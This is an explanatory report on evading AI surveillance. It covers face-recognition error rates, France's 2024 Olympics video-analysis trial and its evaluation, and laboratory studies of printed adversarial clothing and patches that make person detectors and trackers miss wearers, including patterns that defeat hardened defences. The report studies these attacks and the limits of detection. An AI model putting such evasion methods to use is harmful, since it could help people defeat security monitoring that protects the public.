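# How non-state actors evade AI surveillance, and how far automated detection can be relied on

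## What automated surveillance does and how it can be evaded

Automated surveillance uses software to watch for people, objects or events, either in place of a human watcher or to screen material before a person sees it. Governments use it to pick faces out of a street crowd, compare travellers with their passports, spot movement along a border, flag incidents on public cameras and find terrorist videos online. Most of these systems now rely on machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from many examples and matches them against new images.

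Evasion is any deliberate act that makes a detection or recognition system miss or misidentify its target. Non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act for a government, attempt it for very different reasons and usually with little money. Whether they succeed depends on the model and on the equipment and staff around it.

### From the camera to the officer

Suppose police put a camera on a shopping street and load a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. The software must detect a face in the frame before it can try to recognize whose it is. Detection means finding that a person or object is present, and recognition means working out who or what it is. Some systems never attempt to recognize individuals, such as the video analysis that France tried at the 2024 Paris Olympics, which looked for events.

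The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, describes how facial recognition works. A detector finds the face, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 pixels across. A neural network turns that picture into a list of numbers, called a template. A comparator then scores the similarity of two templates. Each developer uses its own scale, so the score is not a probability. A low score can mean that the photographs show different people or that one of them is poor.

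The system's owner chooses a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. An operator then compares the two pictures and decides whether to send an officer, who has to reach the person before they leave.

Evasion can happen at any stage of this chain. Someone who stays out of view gives the detector nothing to analyze. A covered face may go undetected, or may be detected but score below the threshold. Covering a face is a form of obfuscation, which means hiding or altering what a system looks for by ordinary means. An adversarial pattern is an image or texture computed to make a machine-learning model err; researchers often call a printed one an adversarial patch. Attackers may also target the staff who run the system. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard, lists loss of faith in a system as one aim of attackers, with false alarms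 piling up until the staff switch it off. Attackers may also leave the images alone and attack the computers. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force judged that familiar threats such as software flaws, insiders and network attacks "frequently dominate" those specific to AI.

Whether an evader wants a match depends on the kind of search. Verification compares a person with one record, such as a passport photograph, while identification searches a list. The Washington Times (2025) reported that US airports have used both, checking each traveller against an identity document and, in a trial at ten airports, searching among the people whom staff expect that day. A wanted man on a watched street hopes the system finds no match, but an impostor at a passport gate needs one, so the dangerous error at the gate is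 a false match, which lets the wrong person through.

Either of them might attempt a presentation attack, presenting a false or altered face, finger or other trait to a biometric sensor. An impostor can use a face morph, an image blended from two faces that a system may match to both people. The newspaper reported a false match rate of less than 1 in 100,000 for the one-to-one airport check. Testers normally obtain such rates by comparing pictures of unrelated people, so the figure applies to impostors who make no effort to look like the person they claim to be.

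### What the alerts reveal

Four quantities describe how well a watchlist system performs. The hit rate is the share of real targets for which the system raises an alert, and the miss rate is the share for which it doesn't. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases for which it raises an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Raising the threshold for an alert cuts false alarms but increases misses.

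Suppose 1,000,000 people walk past the camera and the police are looking for ten of them. With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the system correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990. Precision is therefore about 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%. More than 99% of the alerts are wrong despite the low false alarm rate, because everyone else outnumbers the wanted people by about 100,000 to one.

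Suppose next that some of the ten learn to evade the system and the hit rate drops to 50%. There are now five correct alerts and still about 1,000 false ones, so the total falls from about 1,009 to 1,005. If false alerts arise independently of one another, their number will typically vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) from one million passers-by to the next, so a fall of four is too small to notice.

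An operator who followed up every alert would count five confirmed matches instead of nine, but could not tell from that drop alone that the system was missing more people. Nobody at the control desk knows that ten wanted people walked past, and at the old hit rate, five matches would also be expected if only five or six had come.

The example's false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic, though it sits at the limit that British police guidance suggests for most uses of live facial recognition. Real systems can do better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation* (2026) tested one live system on video from London and Cardiff streets. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, and with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the evaluation reported a hit rate of 89% and a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700, or about 175 per million passers-by. The table shows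 how the threshold changes the balance between hits and false alerts if ten of those million people are wanted.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts per million | Precision, with 10 wanted people per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | about 1,200 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 92% | about 530 | 1.7% |
| 55 | 89% | about 175 | 4.8% |
| 60 | 87% | about 50 | 15% |

The false alert figures are rough. At threshold 55 they rest on seven false alerts from three people, and the laboratory scaled them down from a test with a list ten times as long. Still, the pattern in the worked example holds. If evasion cut the hit rate at threshold 55 to 50%, alerts would fall from about 184 to 180, while ordinary variation is about 13. A list of only 1,800 faces would cut false alerts to perhaps 18 per million and raise precision to about a third. Even then, the loss of four correct alerts would be no larger than the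 normal variation in false ones.

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 to catch more evaders raises the hit rate by less than five percentage points and multiplies false alerts by seven. It does not help with people whose faces the detector never found, because they have no score to compare with the threshold. The extra false alerts would also fall unevenly. At thresholds of 50 and below, the National Physical Laboratory found statistically significant differences in false alerts between groups, with Black women drawing the most.

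The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face match. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not.

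### Fooling the model and fooling the watcher

Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies set out inflatable tanks in England, opposite Calais, and German analysts studying aerial photographs mistook them for an army. The Belfer Center uses this story to explain how pattern matching goes wrong. The decoys had to look like tanks because people would examine them, but an attack on a model can be far less conspicuous. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, describes altered images that a model misclassifies but a person still recognises easily.

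Such attacks exploit the mathematics of a particular model, so it matters how much the attacker knows about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box assumptions are very strong. Testers adopt them to learn how a system performs against the worst possible attacker rather than a likely one.

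Operators can roughly separate the two sorts of evasion by asking whether an attentive person watching the same footage would have caught what the system missed. A person would notice someone wearing a coat with a computed pattern, so human review is a remedy. A full mask hides the wearer from the guard as well as the camera, so the weakness is in relying on faces, and a better model will not fix it.

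Human operators usually review only the alerts a model raises, and a person who evades the model never triggers one. Reviewing alerts can therefore remove false alarms, but catching people the model missed requires someone to look at the footage itself.

Criminal investigators often set no threshold and instead have the software return a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the person sought is in the database. A reviewer then examines the results of every search, but the true match may rank too low to make the list, or the reviewer may overlook it. The National Academies note that the reviewer may be untrained and under time pressure.

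The evidence suggests that real evaders use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial tool that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages the tool had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it, using ordinary image edits without optimisation.

Others make the same point more broadly about network intrusion detection systems, which look for hostile traffic on computer networks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients, which show how each small change to an input would move a model's output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence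 for such attacks, and adds that outsiders have no access to a deployed model's gradients. Neither paper concerns cameras, so applying this reasoning to them is an inference, but it probably holds because someone evading a camera on the street seldom has access to the model either.

### Why successful evasion rarely enters the record

The web-page study examined only evasion attempts that had partly failed. Its 4,600 pages reached human analysts because the tool could not classify them confidently. A page that evaded detection completely would have been classed as harmless and never reviewed.

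Much of the public record consists of evasion attempts that came to light, because a miss produces no alert to review and the person who got through has reason to keep quiet. Vassilev and colleagues report that an identity-checking service used by several US states for unemployment claims found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including disguises, deepfakes and pictures of other people. That count excludes any attempts the service missed. A successful case became public in 2022, when federal prosecutors described how a New Jersey man had got false driving licences past the same kind of check in a $2.5 million fraud.

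Cases become known mostly when the evader fails, or when an arrest, an audit or a disaster later exposes a success. Dividing known failures by known attempts therefore does not show how often evasion fails. Crude attempts are also the easiest to notice, so the absence of recorded mathematical attacks could mean that nobody made them or that those who did were seldom caught. The record alone cannot show which, but the first explanation seems likelier because simple methods are so cheap.

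Even a miss that investigators discover may not have been evasion, because poor images can also defeat face recognition. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, face recognition failed to identify the attackers although government databases held their photographs. The National Academies describe a later experiment in which modern algorithms identified one of the attackers from a blurred picture, but none identified him from another that combined blur, shadow and a downward view.

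The National Physical Laboratory could measure how many people the system missed because it knew who had walked past the cameras. Its test footage contained 401 volunteers wearing barcoded badges, which staff scanned each time a volunteer walked past, logging nearly 4,000 passes. But organisers had asked the volunteers to walk normally and not to look down at their phones. The laboratory acknowledged that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, intentionally or accidentally, and limited its evaluation to the faces that the system processed. Its 89% hit rate therefore applies to people who were not hiding, and measuring the rate for people who are would require a different test.

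### Who the evaders are

Militants use or prepare violence for political ends. Smugglers move goods or people for gain. Migrants are trying to reach another country to live in, and some are seeking protection from persecution. Protesters gather to make a view heard. All four may avoid cameras, and security writers easily group them together as "adversaries". The categories can overlap, but a migrant who pays a smuggler is not a smuggler for doing so.

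The law treats the same act differently depending on who does it and why. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37* (2020) interprets the right of peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee says that protesters may cover their faces to express a view, guard against reprisals or protect their privacy, "including in the context of new surveillance technologies". Authorities should respect their anonymity unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason. A disguise is not in itself a sign of violent intent. Migrants, with or without papers, have the same right of peaceful assembly as citizens. The Committee also says that states may not use anti-terrorism laws to criminalise merely taking part in a peaceful assembly, and that isolated violence by some participants should not count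 against the rest.

Using a single label for every group would also distort the evidence. An agency that counted every covered face as attempted evasion would mix lawful and hostile conduct, and its figures would rise on the day of a march. One group's success at evasion is weak evidence of another's, since a militant organisation may prepare for months and a family on foot may not know that the camera is there. The Belfer Center, which otherwise treats attacks on AI as a security threat, accepts that they may protect people from oppression under an autocratic government. The consequences of errors differ too. One missed gunman can mean deaths, which may justify a low threshold and many false alerts. Such a threshold is much harder to defend at a demonstration, where most people falsely flagged would be exercising a right.

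## AI video analysis at the 2024 Paris Olympics

France tested AI video analysis at the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games to help protect crowds from terrorism, and Parliament ordered an evaluation before the trial began. There is no known case of anyone trying to evade the software, so the results are a baseline for how it performs on ordinary crowds, staff and trespassers, few of whom had any reason to think about it.

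The Paris police, the national rail operator SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes ran the software on about 800 cameras in some 70 places between April and December 2024. They used it during around thirty events, including concerts, football matches and Christmas markets as well as the Games. The deployment cost about €0.9 million.

Most public knowledge of the trial comes from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the evaluation committee that the law required. The committee had an independent chairman and two groups of members. One consisted of members of parliament, a mayor whose town had stayed out of the trial, and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties. The other represented the services that used the software, including the police, SNCF and RATP.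 The operators also supplied the alert counts, and each chose its own indicators, so the figures are self-assessments that outsiders then examined.

### What the law allowed

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 allowed the trial to run until 31 March 2025. The software could be used only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances exposed them to terrorism or serious harm to people. The cameras had to be at or near the event, or on the public transport serving it. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, for at most a month at a time. The software could analyse images only in real time, so investigators could not run it on old footage to look for an offender.

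An August 2023 decree allowed the software to look for eight types of event: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles moving against the normal direction, intrusion into a forbidden or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, and fires. Officials drew the list from a national risk analysis, which ranked attacks by lone gunmen, suspicious objects, intrusions and dangerous crowding among the most critical threats to the Games.

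The law banned facial recognition, every other use of biometric data, and linking the system to other files of personal data. The software could alert operators to an unattended suitcase, but they could not use it to look for the owner. SNCF and RATP had been testing a European system that could look for owners without biometrics, by matching clothing colour and general build. They cancelled its 2024 operational tests because the new law did not provide for this kind of search either.

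An alert could only draw a person's attention. It could not be the basis for a decision about an individual or for a prosecution, and the operator remained responsible for judging what the picture showed. The screen showed the camera, the time and the type of event, but did not mark the part of the image that had triggered the alert. RATP would have liked such a marker, while SNCF preferred to do without it so that its staff would analyse the scene for themselves. RATP's operators made a first check and passed anything doubtful to a security control room, which decided whether to send a team.

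This arrangement keeps a person in charge but doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The Comité d'évaluation cites a warning from France's national human rights commission that people tend to follow a program's alerts, which leaves agents carrying out its suggestions more than checking them. RATP gave its staff only about an hour of training on the software, and the Paris police gave theirs two.

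### What the operators counted

The table gives the main counts by operator. The last column shows how many alerts the operator itself considered useful.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| SNCF, all events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 (26%) | no count |
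| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 (10%) | 55 across all four types |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | as above |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | as above |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | as above |
| Cannes, film festival | All types | 37,194 | no count | 0 |

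The transport operators had the most trouble with detecting abandoned objects. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from things such as reflections, puddles and changes of light. Another 81 alerts correctly identified unattended objects, but these were cleaning equipment. SNCF considered the remaining 21 alerts, 8% of the total, relevant. RATP had 42 true alerts and 151 false ones, and found two of the alerts useful. The software also sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

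The results for intrusion and crowd density look much better. Between 74% and 79% of intrusion alerts were correct, as were around nine in ten density alerts. SNCF had only five density alerts during the Olympics, all of them correct. But at RATP, only 11 of 1,546 intrusion alerts (0.7%) were useful to security staff, compared with 1% of abandoned-object alerts, even though the software was right far more often about intrusions. One reason so few were useful is that a maintenance worker on the tracks counts as a correct detection. RATP also pointed to the many security teams already in its stations, who could deal with problems without waiting for an alert.

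The two transport operators' last columns measure different things. RATP counted the cases its operators passed to the control room. SNCF counted objects worth a closer look, only one of which led it to send a team during the whole trial. SNCF's totals are also inconsistent. It reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but its counts for the whole trial imply at least 54 false intrusion alerts during the Olympics. Together with the 168 false object alerts, these would put the share of correct alerts at 78% at most.

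The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet using the tool enough. For the Paralympics they reported 431 alerts, of which 55 led the command room to take some action. The Comité d'évaluation counted only interventions in risky situations that would have gone unnoticed without the software. It credited the police with one, in response to an intrusion at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, and SNCF with seven. RATP claimed 62 interventions, but according to the committee these were cases that operators referred to the control room, and only a few led anyone to intervene.

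Cannes had the worst experience. During the film festival in May 2024, two months before the Olympics, its 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute, with one police officer per shift to handle them. Officers processed 25,639 alarms, none of which needed an officer on the ground, and left the other 11,555 unprocessed. The city did better at later events, after the supplier and the police had raised the alert threshold, chosen more suitable cameras and taken longer to prepare. Across all its events, Cannes sent officers to check only one alert, for a weapon at the Christmas market funfair that turned out to be a blunt katana someone had won as a prize.

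### Why nobody knows how much the software missed

None of these counts gives a miss rate. Measuring one requires someone to watch the same footage as the software and note every event it fails to flag, and the operators seldom had staff to spare for this. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for a check on at least a sample of footage, and some operators occasionally did one.

SNCF reviewed the incidents that its command post had logged and found none that the software should have caught on the cameras in the trial. This is limited evidence that the software missed nothing, because the log contains only incidents that somebody noticed. The finding also leaves out gaps in camera coverage, which are not software errors. When crowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, the station got no warning because no camera set up to measure density had a suitable view.

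The Paris police did not check for missed intrusions on their own initiative. On a visit to Vaires-sur-Marne, committee members saw that the software had flagged two police patrols crossing a closed area, and asked whether it had missed any others. The police eventually checked and found that only those two had crossed. Detecting both is a good result, but the patrols were not hiding, and two detections provide very little evidence about the miss rate. Software that missed half of all intruders would still detect both patrols one time in four.

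The committee would have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag, entering a closed area or simulating a fire, and see whether an alert followed. Staged tests are an inexpensive way to measure the miss rate for people who are not hiding, because the testers know what really happened, as they did in the National Physical Laboratory's tests.

Another reason a lack of alerts was hard to interpret is that a calm crowd and an insensitive setting would both produce it. RATP set its crowd-movement detector to respond only to fast movement and received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. Cannes received no density alerts during its festival, which the committee attributed to the high threshold that operators had chosen.

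The trial came closest to testing the software against an adversary when the police were looking for people flying drones without permission near the exhibition centre at the Porte de Versailles. They used intrusion detection on part of the perimeter to narrow the search, but it raised no alert. The police could not tell whether the pilots were somewhere else or the software had missed them.

Saboteurs attacked several high-speed rail lines on the night before the opening ceremony, as members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, have recalled in their work on the 2030 Winter Games. The attack took place away from the Paris-region stations where SNCF had applied the software to cameras, so it did not test the software against serious attackers.

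### Calibration, weather and camera position

Before the interior ministry chose its suppliers, France's national testing laboratory tested five competing products on footage the ministry had made for the purpose. Results in service differed from those in the laboratory. The software was trained on short video clips, and its accuracy fell when a real camera's view did not resemble them. Only two of the chosen products were used, and the Paris police, SNCF and RATP all had the same one, so the evaluation is largely a study of a single program.

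The ministry had also ruled out software that keeps learning while in use, so any improvement during the trial came from people, mainly through calibration. For each camera, staff drew the zone the software should watch and set the limits that would trigger an alert, such as the number of people per square metre. Calibration is fiddly because a camera flattens depth. A passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and shoulders over the track, and if the zone is too large, the software flags them as an intruder.

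The law left little time to calibrate the software well, because it allowed the software to run only around particular events and required a ministry official to supervise the set-up. Cannes had four days to prepare for its festival. The Paris police calibrated during concerts and trade fairs that lasted less than three days. SNCF initially set aside nearly two weeks. During set-up, 437 of SNCF's 662 alerts (66%) were false. In service, 43% of its alerts for intrusions and abandoned objects combined were false.

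The operators had calibrated many cameras in fine weather, and some had to be switched off for a time when the Olympics opened in heavy rain. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and furniture brought in for the Games set off false alerts for abandoned objects. The software worked best with cameras that were low, close and well lit, and in enclosed spaces such as corridors. Operators often mount street cameras high to protect them from theft and damage, which makes the picture less precise.

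The Comité d'évaluation judged the software's overall usefulness "limited but real". It found performance broadly satisfactory for intrusion, wrong-way movement and density, and uneven for abandoned objects and weapons. There were too few crowd movements to judge. Results were very poor for fires and fallen people. The software classified illuminated signs as fires and, in Cannes, a pavement as a person on the ground.

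Operators reduced false alerts during the trial partly by raising thresholds, which also makes a system more likely to miss real events. Nobody measured the misses, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from better detection.

### What operators, senators and critics made of it

The staff mostly liked the software, for reasons that the precision figures do not capture. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. It sets up a security perimeter around about 14,000 abandoned objects a year, and RATP reported that such objects on its network increased by 263% between 2019 and 2023. An evacuation can stop trains, while checking a false alert takes only a look at the screen, so many false alerts may be acceptable if a quick look sometimes finds an object's owner. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trial to continue, and RATP said that it had halved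 its response time after an alert. A Paris police officer was less enthusiastic and told the committee that the software was perhaps the future, but not the present.

The Games were a poor test of the software's benefits. Police, soldiers, stewards and volunteers were everywhere, so an algorithm had little to add. SNCF did not use the software at stations near the Stade de France, which had plenty of officers, or at stations where nobody could have reached the scene in time. It was useful where there were too few staff to see everything but enough to respond, such as at Vaires-sur-Marne, which had a large uninhabited area across the river from the public.

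Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, concluded that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. They called for a longer trial in which users would have more say over products and settings and could use the system beyond sporting, recreational and cultural events. In return, there would be better training, clearer public information and a stronger evaluation. The evaluation matters most, because two more years of alert counts would not reveal the miss rate unless somebody also stages events or samples the footage.

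Critics object less to the software's errors than to the more intrusive surveillance it could lead to. *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024), an article from France's human rights league (LDH), pointed out that the government had used a fast-track procedure to pass the 2023 law although Paris had won the Games in 2017. The league and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net told the evaluation committee that the trial set a worrying precedent. The national data protection authority, the CNIL, had warned years earlier that experiments can accustom people to intrusive surveillance. The committee found that the trial had not infringed civil liberties and left the question of later, more intrusive uses to politicians.

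The operators' requests give that worry some substance. Asked what else they would like, SNCF staff mentioned automatic live searches for individuals. An RATP agent wanted help spotting unlicensed street vendors, and Paris police suggested using the software when a demonstration suddenly changes direction. The last two uses have little to do with the terrorist threat that justified the law. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) reported that the city of Toulouse had tried out a controversial program, and quoted a speaker who said the technology was ready to find a person in live video from a photograph if the law ever allowed it.

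Both sides of the debate over AI video analysis can cite an incident during the Olympics, when a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes on three successive nights. The police considered setting up line-crossing detection to find the cause, but the law did not clearly cover the case and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers identified the animal by going through the camera footage themselves.

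### Where the law stands in late 2026

The government first sought to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. Deputies adopted the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)*, which moved the end of the trial from 31 March 2025 to 31 December 2027. That extension evidently did not survive, since the government's bill on the 2030 Winter Games proposed the same date later in the year. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), tabled for the Socialist group, would have deleted the article extending the trial, and *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended the trial a year earlier than the bill proposed. The law committee rejected both in December 2025. The LDH's *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), a note to a group of senators, warned that the bill's security provisions as a whole would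 gravely violate fundamental freedoms.

The 2027 end date did become law, since deputies working on a later bill proposed replacing it with 2030. Article 19 of that bill would extend the trial to 31 December 2030. The article had been dropped by the time the bill reached the Assemblée nationale, and several deputies tabled amendments to restore it. One, which its sponsors presented as a plain renewal, would keep the existing purposes unchanged. Another, from the right-wing UDR group, would restore the Senate's version, which also covers certain buildings and other places. Authorisations there would last as long as the permit for the cameras themselves, instead of being limited to one month. The trial can therefore continue until at least the end of 2027, and whether it continues after that depends on Article 19.

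## Printed patterns that confuse person detectors in the laboratory

The French trial tested software on people who had no reason to hide from it. For about ten years, academic researchers have studied what happens when someone does everything possible to stay undetected. They have nearly always used detectors running on their own computers.

The work began with *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which described attacks on leading face recognition models using things a person could wear. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) targeted an earlier stage of surveillance, the detection of people. The detector found a person standing in front of the camera but missed one holding up a printed picture. People had seemed a hard target because, unlike road signs, they vary widely in shape, pose and clothing.

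Researchers then moved from printed paper to T-shirts, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), and later to whole outfits. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) report in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that from about 2021 researchers also tried to fool thermal cameras and software that follows people through a video, and that since 2024 more studies have varied the camera and the distance.

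### Why a model misses what a person sees

A person detector scores each region of a picture by how strongly it resembles the people in the detector's training images. Regions that score above a threshold, often 0.5, count as people. The score combines a very large number of measurements of the picture, using weights learned in training.

Each measurement has little effect on the detector's score, but the effects add up. If 10,000 measurements each lowered the score by one ten-thousandth of a point, it would fall by a whole point, enough to go from certain detection to zero. Real detectors do more than add up measurements, but the same thing can happen in them. A computed pattern pushes many measurements toward a lower score at once, which an ordinary print is extremely unlikely to do.

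Someone watching the same video sees the print, but also a head, two legs and a way of walking. The viewer ignores the print because it has no bearing on whether a person is there. A detector can't check its measurements against a separate concept of a person. The pattern doesn't have to look like another object, because the detector drops the wearer from its results once the score falls below the threshold.

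Researchers still disagree about which cues image models depend on. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the influential view that these models rely on texture with newer experiments suggesting that they rely on local shape.

Bold clothing alone has little effect. Huang and colleagues also tested plain white, plain grey and random patterns on two detectors, and each fooled them less than 15% of the time. Without these controls, researchers can't separate the effect of a computed pattern from the effect of covering part of someone's body.

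### What recent tests measured

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dressed two people in printed shirts and trousers for *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Huang and colleagues filmed wearers from raised cameras, as street cameras would. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed printed patterns with a phone for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers from the Belgian and Dutch defence academies, added patterns to existing pictures on a computer, without printing them, for *Vision Transformers*.

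| Study | Target | Set-up | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, a research detector | Two people filmed while turning round | 4 m | Detector missed the wearer in 96% of frames |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLO-v5, an openly published detector | Ten videos, half of them outdoors, from cameras 3 m and 5 m up | 5 to 30 m in a separate test | Detector found the wearer in 8% to 36% of frames, against 100% in ordinary clothes |
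| Zheng and colleagues | Research detectors | 30 patterns, 540 frames, one phone camera | 3, 6 and 9 m | Average precision for people rose from 60% close up to 85% at the longest distance |
| Cools and colleagues | Four research models that sort pictures into "person" and "not a person" | Edited pictures only | None | Models missed the person in 40% to 99.97% of pictures |

Average precision reflects both the share of people a detector finds and the share of its detections that are correct, and 100% is perfect. It measures something different from a miss rate, so the rows cannot be ranked against one another. None of the four studies tested a deployed product.

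The samples are small. Every success rate that Zhang and colleagues report for their printed clothes is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that they tested each design on 128 frames. The frames show two people, both in their twenties and between 178 and 188 cm tall. Neighbouring frames from one video are similar, so 128 of them contain far less information than images of 128 separate passers-by would.

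In the defence academies' study, the pattern filled 30% to 60% of the picture, and a blank board of that size would also hide much of a person. Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with random patterns to future work, so the study does not show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. They also call for tests with printed patterns under real conditions.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) concludes that its printed patterns make people effectively invisible to detection systems in the real world. That conclusion goes well beyond its evidence, which comes from controlled trials with volunteers at different distances and viewing angles.

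Attacks also tend to work less well when other researchers test them. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 23 published attacks, about half of them meant to hide people, in a driving simulator for *PADetBench*. They ran more than 8,000 evaluations against 48 detectors, controlling the weather, distance and angle. The attacks did less well than the original papers had reported. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because newer detectors are more robust and their own conditions were more varied than in the original tests.

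Huang and colleagues found something similar when they applied patterns computed against an older detector to three newer ones. With six earlier designs, the newer detectors still found between 92% and 98% of people. With the team's own pattern, two of the detectors found 64% and 67% of people, but the third still found 92%. Updating a detector may therefore make a pattern less effective even if the operator doesn't know the pattern exists, but this isn't guaranteed, and someone could compute a new one.

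### What a single-frame score leaves out

Most of these rates are calculated per frame, but a surveillance system watches someone for as long as they remain in view. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that this changes how the whole literature should be read, since an attack that hides someone in one frame may achieve little if the system detects them again a moment later.

In Huang and colleagues' videos, detectors found the wearer in 8% to 36% of frames. At 36%, the pattern hides the wearer in nearly two frames out of three. But if each look by the detector were independent of the others, the wearer would have only about a 1% chance of escaping ten looks. At 8%, the chance would be a little under a half for ten looks and about 2% for fifty.

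Successive frames are not independent, because a pose or a patch of shade that defeats the detector in one frame will probably do so in the next. Huang and colleagues therefore measured unbroken runs of misses at a simulated road junction. Against the older detector, the longest run was typically about 11 frames, or roughly half a second at 25 frames a second, and at worst about 29 frames, or just over a second.

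How much a gap in detection matters depends on the operator's alert rule. A system that alerts on any single detection would catch most such people, but one that requires several detections in a row to reduce false alarms might not.

Results varied widely for tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame into one person's path. Huang and colleagues tried the same pattern on four research trackers, and the tracking failure rates were 57%, 89%, 29% and 6%, compared with between 5% and 15% for ordinary clothing. The two trackers with the highest failure rates depend on the detector's output in every frame. The least affected tracker follows a target by matching its appearance, but someone has to point out the target first, so it could not have found the person in a crowd.

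Huang and colleagues found that success against some detectors fell close to zero from certain angles, and several cameras watching the same place give the system views from several directions. The effect of distance varied between tests. The detector in the phone test recovered as people moved further away, whereas Huang and colleagues found that detection of their wearers got worse with distance.

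Many sites use thermal cameras at night, either alone or alongside ordinary ones, and a test in visible light shows very little about them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) covers attacks on thermal cameras alone. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothing against research detectors that combine both kinds of image. Five volunteers took part, with ordinary and random-pattern clothing as controls, and the study reports success in a range of scenes. The physical comparison left out two rival methods because their special materials made them hard to reproduce. Someone without a laboratory would probably struggle to reproduce them too.

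Tests also differ in how closely they resemble everyday wear. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* described an intruder holding a piece of cardboard towards the camera, which any guard would notice. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) showed its patterns on a flat screen so that others could repeat the test fairly. This is sensible for comparing methods, but screens do not crease, get wet or get covered by a rucksack as clothing does.

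Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange these tests in five successive stages: digital, physical in a laboratory, across different distances and cameras, over time, and against visible and thermal sensing together. Most papers cover the early stages, but far fewer cover all five.

### Defences and how well they carry over

One response is to train the detector on attacked images so that it finds people despite the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that clothes designed to fool an ordinary detector evaded it in 96% of frames, but evaded a version hardened in this way in only 5%. When they designed a new pattern against the hardened version, the success rate rose to 77%.

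The test may be a little unfair to the method. The training used faint changes spread over whole images, because Zhang and colleagues knew of no such training designed for detectors facing physical attacks. Still, the result shows that a low miss rate against existing patterns is weak evidence of how a detector will handle new ones. A single outfit, computed with knowledge of only two of the study's nine defences, got past all nine in at least 65% of frames.

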